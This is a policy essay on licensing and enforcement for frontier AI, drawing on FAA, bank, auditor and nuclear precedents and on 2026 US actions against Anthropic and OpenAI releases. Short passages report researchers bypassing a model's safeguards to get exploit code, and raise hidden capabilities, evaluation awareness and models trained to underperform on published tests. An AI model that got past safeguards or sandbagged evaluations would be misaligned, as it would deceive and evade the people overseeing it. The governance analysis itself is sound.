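In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Khan says it would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails the tests. The FAA is a natural model because flying is very safe and airliners need its approval to carry passengers. But the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

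The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets approved employees of the manufacturer certify some of the work on its behalf. When the Boeing 737 MAX was being certified, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people. The FAA handled some of the most important decisions itself, but it eventually let Boeing assess the safety of MCAS, a new piece of flight-control software.

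MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and a wrong reading from one sensor could trigger it. During development Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and extended the system to low speeds. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about the extension to low speeds. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022. The manuals did not explain MCAS, and most pilots learned of it only after the first crash.

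Boeing had tested in a simulator what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the tests had not reproduced the sensor failure that would cause this or the several alarms that would distract the crew at the same time. An inspector who checked only that a test had taken place would have found nothing wrong. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work independently.

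The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who certify work on its behalf. The law also forbids manufacturers to put undue pressure on those employees and makes companies disclose safety-critical information. Boeing's employees still certify some of its work, although the FAA has since become stricter in other ways, such as by capping production.

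Shreves, in *AI Alignment Is a Governance Problem*, calls the FAA's delegation to Boeing a direct analogy for AI companies' evaluations of themselves. The analogy partly understates the difficulty, because FAA engineers could have understood MCAS if they had known about it and looked closely, whereas an AI regulator could have all the information and still not know whether a model was safe. It is also somewhat unfair to delegation, since American airlines had an excellent safety record under much the same arrangement in the decade before the crashes. The FAA's particular mistake was to let Boeing handle a new and changing system that the FAA did not understand, and most of what a regulator would want to delegate in frontier AI is also new, changing and not understood by the regulator.

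### Capture

Boeing's influence came partly from knowing its aircraft better than the FAA did. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, often begins when the agency depends on the industry's knowledge. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal regulation would have the US evaluation centre develop some of its methods with the firms it measures. Khan warns that a body which keeps revising its own standards is "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party". She recommends public consultation on each change, which would slow the agency but give critics a chance to object.

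Career moves are another route. The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others lists where its contributors now work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Guha's co-authors, moved from the Carnegie Endowment to Anthropic. Michael Chen left Oxford for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) with Ramakrishnan before joining the White House science office. He later moved from a policy institute to OpenAI.

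None of these moves is evidence of improper influence. Few people understand frontier AI, and a government that refused to hire anyone from a lab or a policy institute would exclude most of them. But an official who hopes to work for a lab soon may hesitate to deny its model a license. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce the temptation, but it would also make the official's job less attractive unless the agency paid more.

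Politicians can influence an evaluator too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the US centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that findings could be softened to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

Critics also charge that leading firms want licences because licences keep competitors out. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency the most headline-grabbing example of the industry's embrace of regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan's site described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture. Guha and colleagues cite research linking physicians' political spending to a higher chance that a state will license health occupations. They also cite a median cost of $1.141 billion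 to bring a new drug to market, which few newcomers can afford.

Self-interest does not explain all the support. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, backed a federal licensing system in the institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, and neither sells AI models. OpenAI's position does not fit the theory either. Altman had turned against mandatory approval by 2025, and under the company's 2026 plan the government must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. A firm that mainly wanted protection from newcomers would have had good reason to keep asking for licensing.

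Excluding competitors makes a licence more valuable, which may make its holder more careful. But it also gives the holder more money and more reason to spend it on winning over the regulator. If the regulator becomes friendly, its threats may not deter the holder much.

### Ways to ask less of the regulator

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. A licence of this kind could set conditions on a company's process, such as four weeks of testing, a sealed test environment, complete records and a minimum period of access for outside testers. An inspector could check most of these conditions without being able to do AI research.

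Process conditions reduce the expertise needed for enforcement and can work well as a deterrent to cutting corners. A regulator could punish a firm for cutting a four-week test to two weeks without proving that the full test would have found anything more. Specialists would still have to choose the tests and replace them as models changed, but they could do this once for all firms. However, a firm could satisfy every condition and still release a model that is dangerous in ways nobody knows how to test for.

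A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The firm has to make the argument, and the regulator can refuse permission if it finds the argument unconvincing. Britain uses safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar form. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, for instance that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and supports some of them with further claims. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Dividing the argument into claims makes it easier to attack, because a critic can say which claim is weak. But several of the conclusions are that something is "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and a regulator would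 have to decide whether that was good enough.

Safety cases therefore put the burden of proof on the company, which helps an agency that would struggle to prove a danger in court. They do much less to reduce the agency's need for expertise, because it has to find the flaws in an argument written by people who know the system better. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the independent adviser had not checked their work properly.

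**Government-run tests** still require expertise, but they bring it into the government. Their advantage is independence, and Khan suggests that with only about five frontier labs, a government tester could be faster to set up than a new industry of private assessors.

A single tester can also become a bottleneck. After the July incident, the UK institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and could not resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had to tighten its controls on internet access, start monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsider how it designed them. If a licence had depended on those tests, the labs would have had to wait, or the government would have had to let them release models without the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer may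 go ahead after a deadline even if the tests are unfinished. Khan observes that the strength of the requirement would then depend on the centre's capacity to finish on time.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would move the judgement of safety claims to independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. They could pay salaries closer to the labs' and would have the right to see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. Unlike Boeing's certifying staff, their employees would not work for the company they were judging, although the developer would still choose and pay the organisation.

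The government would still need enough expertise to tell a good verifier from a bad one. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the licensing rules. It also provides for an annual report to Congress on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. A congressional watchdog can check who owns and pays a verifier, but it would find it much harder to check whether the verifier's judgements are sound.

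Those judgements would have to meet a very demanding standard. A developer's precautions count as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes, but at 2% the expected loss is $200 billion and it fails. Two competent verifiers' estimates of that chance could easily differ by a factor of four, and a developer would have a strong incentive to hire the more optimistic verifier.

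A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend work on the model. The Secretary would probably have fewer experts than either the verifier or the lab, and would have to decide quickly whether to halt that work at one of the country's most valuable companies.

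## Whether a leading firm's licence would ever be revoked

Even with proof of a serious breach, a regulator may decide that revoking the licence would do more harm than the breach did. Businesses would lose a service they had built their work around, government agencies would have to replace software, and many blameless employees would lose their jobs. This harm grows with the number of people who depend on the firm. The firm knows this, so the threat of revocation deters it less as more people come to depend on it.

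Suppose revoking a lab's licence would cost the public $20 billion in disruption, while letting the lab continue would cause $5 billion in expected harm from further breaches. A regulator that compared only these figures would not revoke the licence. It might still revoke it to deter other labs, but only if it valued that deterrence at more than $15 billion. If the lab were smaller and revocation would cost the public only $2 billion, the regulator would revoke the licence.

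AI labs are easier to replace than many large firms, since customers can often switch to a rival's model quickly and the big cloud companies sell models from several developers. But a government that fears losing a race with China may be unwilling to close one of about five leading labs. And if a lab did close, somebody would still have to guard its model weights.

The best evidence on what regulators do in this position comes from other industries.

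### Two banks in 2012

On 6 August 2012, New York's Department of Financial Services accused the British bank Standard Chartered of hiding about 60,000 transactions, worth at least $250 billion, for Iranian clients. It ordered the bank to explain why it should keep its state licence. The bank replied that less than $14 million of the transactions had broken the rules. Its market value fell by about $17 billion the next day.

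On 14 August, a day before the hearing, Standard Chartered agreed to pay $340 million, accept an outside monitor and concede that the conduct involved $250 billion in transactions. Federal agencies had been investigating the bank for more than two years and settled for another $327 million that December.

New York's threat to revoke Standard Chartered's licence was believable partly because carrying it out would have done New York little harm. Most of the bank's customers were in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. An American regulator that threatened to revoke OpenAI's or Google's licence would be threatening a service that American voters and the regulator's own colleagues use.

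The bank settled within eight days, but it took years to improve its compliance. The monitor found that the bank's software had missed many suspicious transactions, and in August 2014 the bank paid New York another $300 million. In 2019 American and British authorities collected about $1.1 billion more. Most of the sanctions violations in the 2019 case were old, but some had continued until 2014. The monitor was probably the most useful part of the 2012 settlement, because it discovered failures that the bank had not fixed.

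HSBC, a much larger British bank, avoided prosecution in December 2012. It admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American arm, and paid $1.9 billion, about 9% of that year's pre-tax profit. Lanny Breuer, who led the Justice Department's criminal division, said that if prosecutors had charged HSBC, it "would almost certainly have lost its banking license" in the United States and the whole banking system would have been destabilised.

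*Too Big to Jail*, a 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found that Justice Department leaders had overruled their own money-laundering specialists, who wanted to prosecute HSBC. Britain's finance minister had also warned the Americans that prosecution could endanger financial stability. That fear may have been exaggerated, because a money-laundering conviction would have required the federal bank regulator to hold a hearing on HSBC's charter, but not to revoke it.

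The investigation and the monitor evidently changed HSBC's conduct, though not quickly or completely. The bank enlarged its American anti-money-laundering staff nearly tenfold during the investigation, and prosecutors dropped the charges when the five-year agreement ended in 2017. But the monitor had complained of slow progress, and in 2021 Britain's financial regulator fined the bank £63.9 million for weak monitoring of transactions between 2010 and 2018.

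American authorities handled a similar case differently in 2024. TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering and paid about $3.1 billion. Its regulator capped the assets of its American banks at $434 billion but let the bank keep its charter. Prosecutors could convict the bank without causing the collapse that Breuer had feared, partly because the regulator was willing to use a sanction well short of closure.

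### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

A leading firm can lose its right to operate. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In March 2002, prosecutors charged it with obstructing an investigation into Enron, an energy company it had audited. Clients left before the trial began. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron.

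The Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. That August, prosecutors accepted $456 million from KPMG, another of the big accounting firms, and deferred charges over illegal tax shelters. KPMG's collapse would have left only three large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies. Andersen's collapse may therefore have made the threat of a penalty that would destroy one of the remaining firms less believable.

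Andersen had received a much milder sanction the year before. In June 2001 it paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, and accepted a court order against further violations. Its staff shredded Enron documents that autumn. Regulators had no chance to find out whether a penalty such as a six-month ban on new clients would have changed the firm's habits.

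It is also impossible to tell whether Arthur Andersen's destruction made other auditors more careful. Congress passed a law in July 2002 that created a new audit regulator and made executives certify their companies' accounts, so later improvements could have come from the law.

An AI lab could suffer a similar loss of customers if a regulator merely opened revocation proceedings, because banks and hospitals would look for another supplier at once, even if the regulator expected to settle. Labs therefore have reason to fear such proceedings, but a cautious regulator also has reason not to open them.

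### Limits on growth at Wells Fargo and Boeing

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management and controls. Employees had opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised, and a $185 million settlement in 2016 had not resolved the regulators' concerns about how the bank was run. The bank could keep serving customers while the cap was in place.

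The cap on Wells Fargo lasted seven years, until June 2025. In that time, the bank's rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion. Wells Fargo replaced its chief executive, changed much of its board and added thousands of risk and control staff. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap only after the bank had carried out the required improvements and an outside party had reviewed them.

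Regulators continued to penalise the bank while the cap was in place. In 2021 one fined it $250 million for making too little progress on its mortgage business. In December 2022 the federal consumer regulator ordered it to pay $3.7 billion for mistreating customers with car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, although some of that conduct predated the cap. The bank does seem to have improved, but seven years is a very long time in AI, and there is no comparable bank without a cap to show how much of the improvement the cap caused.

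A government may also loosen a limited sanction when it needs the firm. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed the cap so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. An AI regulator might similarly exempt a restricted lab whose model could help defend against a cyberattack.

In January 2024 the FAA chose to cap Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 on 5 January. The panel blew out because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines.

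Boeing retrained workers, did less work out of sequence and reported fewer defects in the fuselages from its main supplier. In September 2025 the FAA was confident enough to let the company resume issuing some aircraft's final safety certificates itself. These changes indicate better manufacturing, but serious accidents are too rare for two years of flights to show whether the aircraft became safer.

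The cap was only partly responsible, because quality problems and a strike kept Boeing's production below 38 aircraft a month for most of the period. The cap mattered more once Boeing recovered and had to satisfy the FAA before it could expand production. By comparison, the FAA proposed fines of only $3.1 million for safety violations that included the missing bolts.

### The shutdown of Peach Bottom

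On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down. Operators had been sleeping in the control room, and supervisors had known. The Philadelphia Electric Company kept its licence but could not run the reactors, so the order was in effect a suspension.

The company's first restart plan focused on the operators. The NRC rejected it because it did not deal with the managers who had let the problem continue. An industry safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also criticised the company's leadership in a letter to its board. The chief executive and the president left in 1988, and the first reactor did not restart until April 1989.

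The NRC's $1.25 million fine was a record at the time, but the shutdown was far more expensive. Philadelphia Electric had to buy electricity elsewhere for two years and later paid the plant's other owners about $130 million to settle their claims. The NRC could wait because customers still had power from other plants.

Peach Bottom's performance improved under new managers, and in 2003 the NRC extended its licence by 20 years. But in 2007 a guard's video showed security contractors asleep at the plant. They worked for a different company and did not run the reactors, but the episode suggests that even a costly shutdown will not keep people at a plant alert for decades.

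Peach Bottom is the most encouraging of these cases for supporters of licensing. The regulator shut down a major firm's plant, rejected a superficial remedy and waited for better management. It did this by credibly threatening to keep the plant closed, and did not have to close it permanently.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, drew a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base because a regulator uses it most often. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension and, at the tip, revocation. The regulator normally starts with persuasion, moves up if the firm resists and moves back down if it cooperates.

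One argument is that a regulator with only one drastic sanction will rarely be able to use it. Politicians and judges would consider it absurd to revoke a licence over a late report, so a firm could file many reports late without risk. A small penalty for the same offence would give the firm a reason to comply.

A limited sanction can deter a firm better than revocation if the firm thinks the regulator is much more likely to impose it. Take the earlier example of a $500 million shortcut. If the regulator can prove half of all breaches, and the firm sees only a 0.5% chance of then losing its $50 billion licence, the firm expects to lose just $125 million. Suppose instead that the regulator can restrict the firm's training for three months, at a cost to the firm of $2 billion, and the firm expects it to do so in 60% of proven cases. The expected loss is then $600 million, which is enough to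 deter the shortcut.

Revocation still has a use in this system. A firm that ignored a training restriction would face suspension, and one that then ignored the suspension would face revocation. By then the firm would have publicly defied the regulator several times, so politicians would find it harder to defend. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that the power to impose severe penalties lets a regulator rely mostly on persuasion.

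The pyramid suits repeated dealings between a regulator and a few firms, which is how frontier AI regulation would probably work. But if moving up it took five steps of three months each, the regulator would need fifteen months to reach revocation, and a lab might release several generations of models in that time. An AI regulator would therefore need permission to skip steps when a breach was dangerous or deliberate.

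Firms can also pretend to cooperate. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, the NRC noticed that it would have left the company's worst problem in place. A regulator that could not judge an AI lab's corrective plan might reduce the penalty just because the plan was well written.

### Sanctions for an AI developer

For frontier developers, the pyramid might have the following steps. The examples assume that the regulator can prove the breach.

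| Sanction | Breach that might justify it | Cost to the developer | Cost to its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective order | A missing test report | Staff time | None |
| Delayed release | A four-week test cut to two | Part of its lead | A later upgrade |
| Limit on training or internal use | Repeated containment failures | Slower progress on its next models | None at first |
| Suspension | Hiding a dangerous test result | Its licensed business, for a time | Temporary loss of the service |
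| Revocation | Repeated deception or defiance of orders | Its licensed business, permanently | Permanent loss of the service |

Delaying a model's release is a fitting penalty for shortening a safety test because the firm loses the time it saved. But the regulator would have to detect the breach before the model went on sale.

A limit on training most resembles the Wells Fargo cap. The lab could keep serving its current models, so its customers would lose nothing at first, but its rivals would go on developing better models. The limit would therefore hurt a lab that is racing its rivals while doing fairly little harm to the public. For that reason, a regulator's threat to impose it would probably be believed, even by a very large firm.

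Enforcing the limit would be harder than counting a bank's assets. A lab might train a model through an affiliate or describe a new training run as maintenance of an existing model. The regulator would need to monitor the lab's use of computing power, including any it rented from cloud companies. Limits on internal use would be even harder to enforce, because staff may use the same model to write software, conduct research and test other models. To enforce a ban on using it for AI research, the regulator might have to rely on the lab's own logs.

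The regulator could also punish managers instead of revoking the company's licence. In 2020 a US bank regulator banned John Stumpf, Wells Fargo's former chief executive, from the industry and fined him $17.5 million. A lab could replace a chief executive much more easily than its customers could replace the lab, so a threat to punish an individual is more believable than a threat to revoke the licence. But it might discourage talented people from taking jobs in which they could be blamed for a subordinate's mistake, so the law should require proof of personal fault.

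The threat of revocation would be more believable if revocation did less damage to the lab's customers. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest American banks have had to plan for their own orderly failure. A licence could similarly require an AI lab to plan how another approved company would run its models for existing customers and protect the weights. The lab would still lose its business, but hospitals that used its software would not have to switch within a week.

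Legislators can also limit the regulator's discretion. Under a 1991 law, American bank regulators must generally close a bank within 90 days of its capital falling to 2% of its assets. An AI law could similarly require a minimum suspension for deliberately giving the regulator false test results. An automatic rule for models that are too dangerous would be much harder to write, because no single number measures a model's danger as well as capital measures a bank's ability to absorb losses.

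### Sanctions in pending federal bills

The main federal proposals in late 2026 provide for fines and stop orders but few measures in between. The exception is Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would let a regulator refuse to approve a model's release.

| Proposal | Ordinary duties and penalties | Power over a model | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Most violations cost up to $1 million a day | Commerce Department can restrict development, release or internal use if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Introduced in the House |
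| Trahan's revisions to it | Stricter state laws would survive | Government can block dangerous models | Summary released on 19 November, without bill text by 30 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day for breaking its requirements | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Civil penalties for violations | Government can stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft released on 2 December |
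| Senate draft | Duty to design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Government can block the release of unsafe models | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |

The FRONTIER Act describes its stop orders in the most detail. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the case. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding of danger. Even without a renewal, a lab could lose about four and a half months.

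A developer could not easily use the courts to delay complying with an order. Except on constitutional grounds, it could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, and filing a lawsuit would not suspend the final order. It also could not avoid the order by making a modified copy of the model, or by training a new one largely on the old one's outputs, unless the Secretary had allowed this.

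But these orders are meant to prevent disasters, not to punish misconduct. The Secretary must lift an order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose a lab cut a required test in half and later showed the model was safe. The Secretary could not delay the next release as a penalty, so the lab would face only fines and perhaps a court order to comply. A $1 million daily fine would match the $500 million gain from the shortcut only after 500 days of a continuing violation.

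The bill punishes defiance of a stop order more heavily. A developer could owe $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might be able to afford the fine, but its executives would probably worry more about prison.

The Secretary would make the final decision and would have to consult only the department's under secretary for AI security. As a politician responsible for promoting American business, the Secretary might hesitate to stop a leading American company. The bill requires the Secretary to tell Congress about each order within three days, but not to explain a decision against issuing one. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under this section.

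BillTrack50 lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act. One of them, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to consider the bill in September and to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan's revisions would displace only state rules weaker than the federal ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), so a developer might still face state penalties if federal officials were reluctant to act.

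The AI Kill Switch Act, which has a narrower purpose, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Roll Call reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill applies to systems offered to other people and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

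Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in January, when he will become chair of the House Democratic caucus. The new position should help him if he has to reintroduce it.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe its emergency power as "targeted" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They also promise developers due process and would let states adopt stronger protections. Limiting the power to serious and immediate dangers makes it easier to defend politically. But, as with the FRONTIER Act, the power might not apply to a lab that shortened a test, because doing so does not necessarily create an immediate danger.

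The Senate negotiators considered a power that might apply earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let officials block the release of certain models they judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. A lab that tested a model inadequately could then face a delayed launch, provided the law let officials treat missing evidence as a reason to call the model unsafe. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have. A block on release alone would also let the lab keep training the model and using it internally.

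The Senate talks included the majority leader, John Thune, and the Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Cruz had cancelled an earlier committee session on AI to focus on child safety.

An older Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal sets a minimum fine, whereas the House bills set maximums. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a compulsory federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for developers that do not comply. A minimum prevents a timid official from reducing the fine to almost nothing, but the official could still decide not to bring a case. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Like the other bills before this Congress, it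 will expire in early January 2027 unless it becomes law.

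## What the US government's control over model releases changed in 2026

In June 2026, without waiting for Congress to pass a stop-order bill, the Trump administration used export-control law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a launch because officials asked it to. Neither company needed a licence to develop AI, but the episode is the closest yet to a test of how leading American labs behave when the government can keep a model from their customers.

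### An order that ruled out licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a certain threshold would become a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified.

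The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model qualified and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Officials would help choose those partners. The same section states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

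The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier, tougher draft proposed 90 days of compulsory testing. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A lab reading the final order in early June had good reason to think the government would not block a launch.

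### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from both models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied wherever they lived and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could give them access only with an export licence, which is permission to share a technology with foreigners and is unrelated to safety standards for developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News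 Times (2026).

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it withdrew both models for all users. Its older models stayed on sale.

The trouble had started when Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

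The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to Mythos the same day, according to Reddie (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

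In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners, and that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

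OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time (Quartz, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and the people who defend computer systems.

The Commerce Department's evaluation centre, CAISI, then tested the model further, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*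 (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The official was right about the text of the executive order, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models in an evening and could hardly have regarded the request as optional.

### The unpublished framework and later releases

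Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and presented it to selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the companies could not photograph the final text and have had to rely largely on memory.

Outsiders therefore know about the framework from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either criterion. One person told Axios that the government's definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean".

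A White House official defended the secrecy in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a published list of hacking tasks. Secrecy makes much less sense for the procedure, such as how a company should submit a model and how long officials have to reply.

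OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that a select group of customers got the model before its broader release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections because of the model's "critical" cyber rating. OpenAI's own rules could explain both the protections and the gradual launch, so Astra is weak evidence of what government review achieved.

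The August framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public did not know. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to determine how officials should have handled later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The framework may have changed little anyway, since Semafor reported that it would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

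### What the labs changed

The restrictions changed when the models reached customers and who got them first, but it is harder to show that they changed the safety work.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fable 5 offline for 18 days | Public release 13 days after the preview |
| Access | Mythos 5 limited to an approved list | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Safeguards | A new filter against the reported bypass | "Many changes", which Altman did not describe |
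| Testing | A promise of expanded early access for the government | More CAISI tests before public release |
| Staffing | A promise of teams for joint work with the government | Experts sent to Washington during the tests |

Anthropic's new filter, a small AI system that monitors for the behaviour the Amazon researchers had produced, is the best evidence of a technical change. It blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding requests more often, so the company accepted a worse product for paying customers in order to resume sales. A government order can evidently get a leading lab to change its safeguards within 18 days.

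It is doubtful that the change made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests were right, a criminal could have got the same help from Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A lab under threat will fix whatever officials complain about, so the benefit depends on whether officials identify the right problems.

Much of Anthropic's other safety work came before the order. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. Its staff had also worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. Anthropic's later promises included computing power for government testing and a team to monitor reports of new bypasses around the clock. But the company described its promises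 to the government as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so the increase in safety work is hard to measure.

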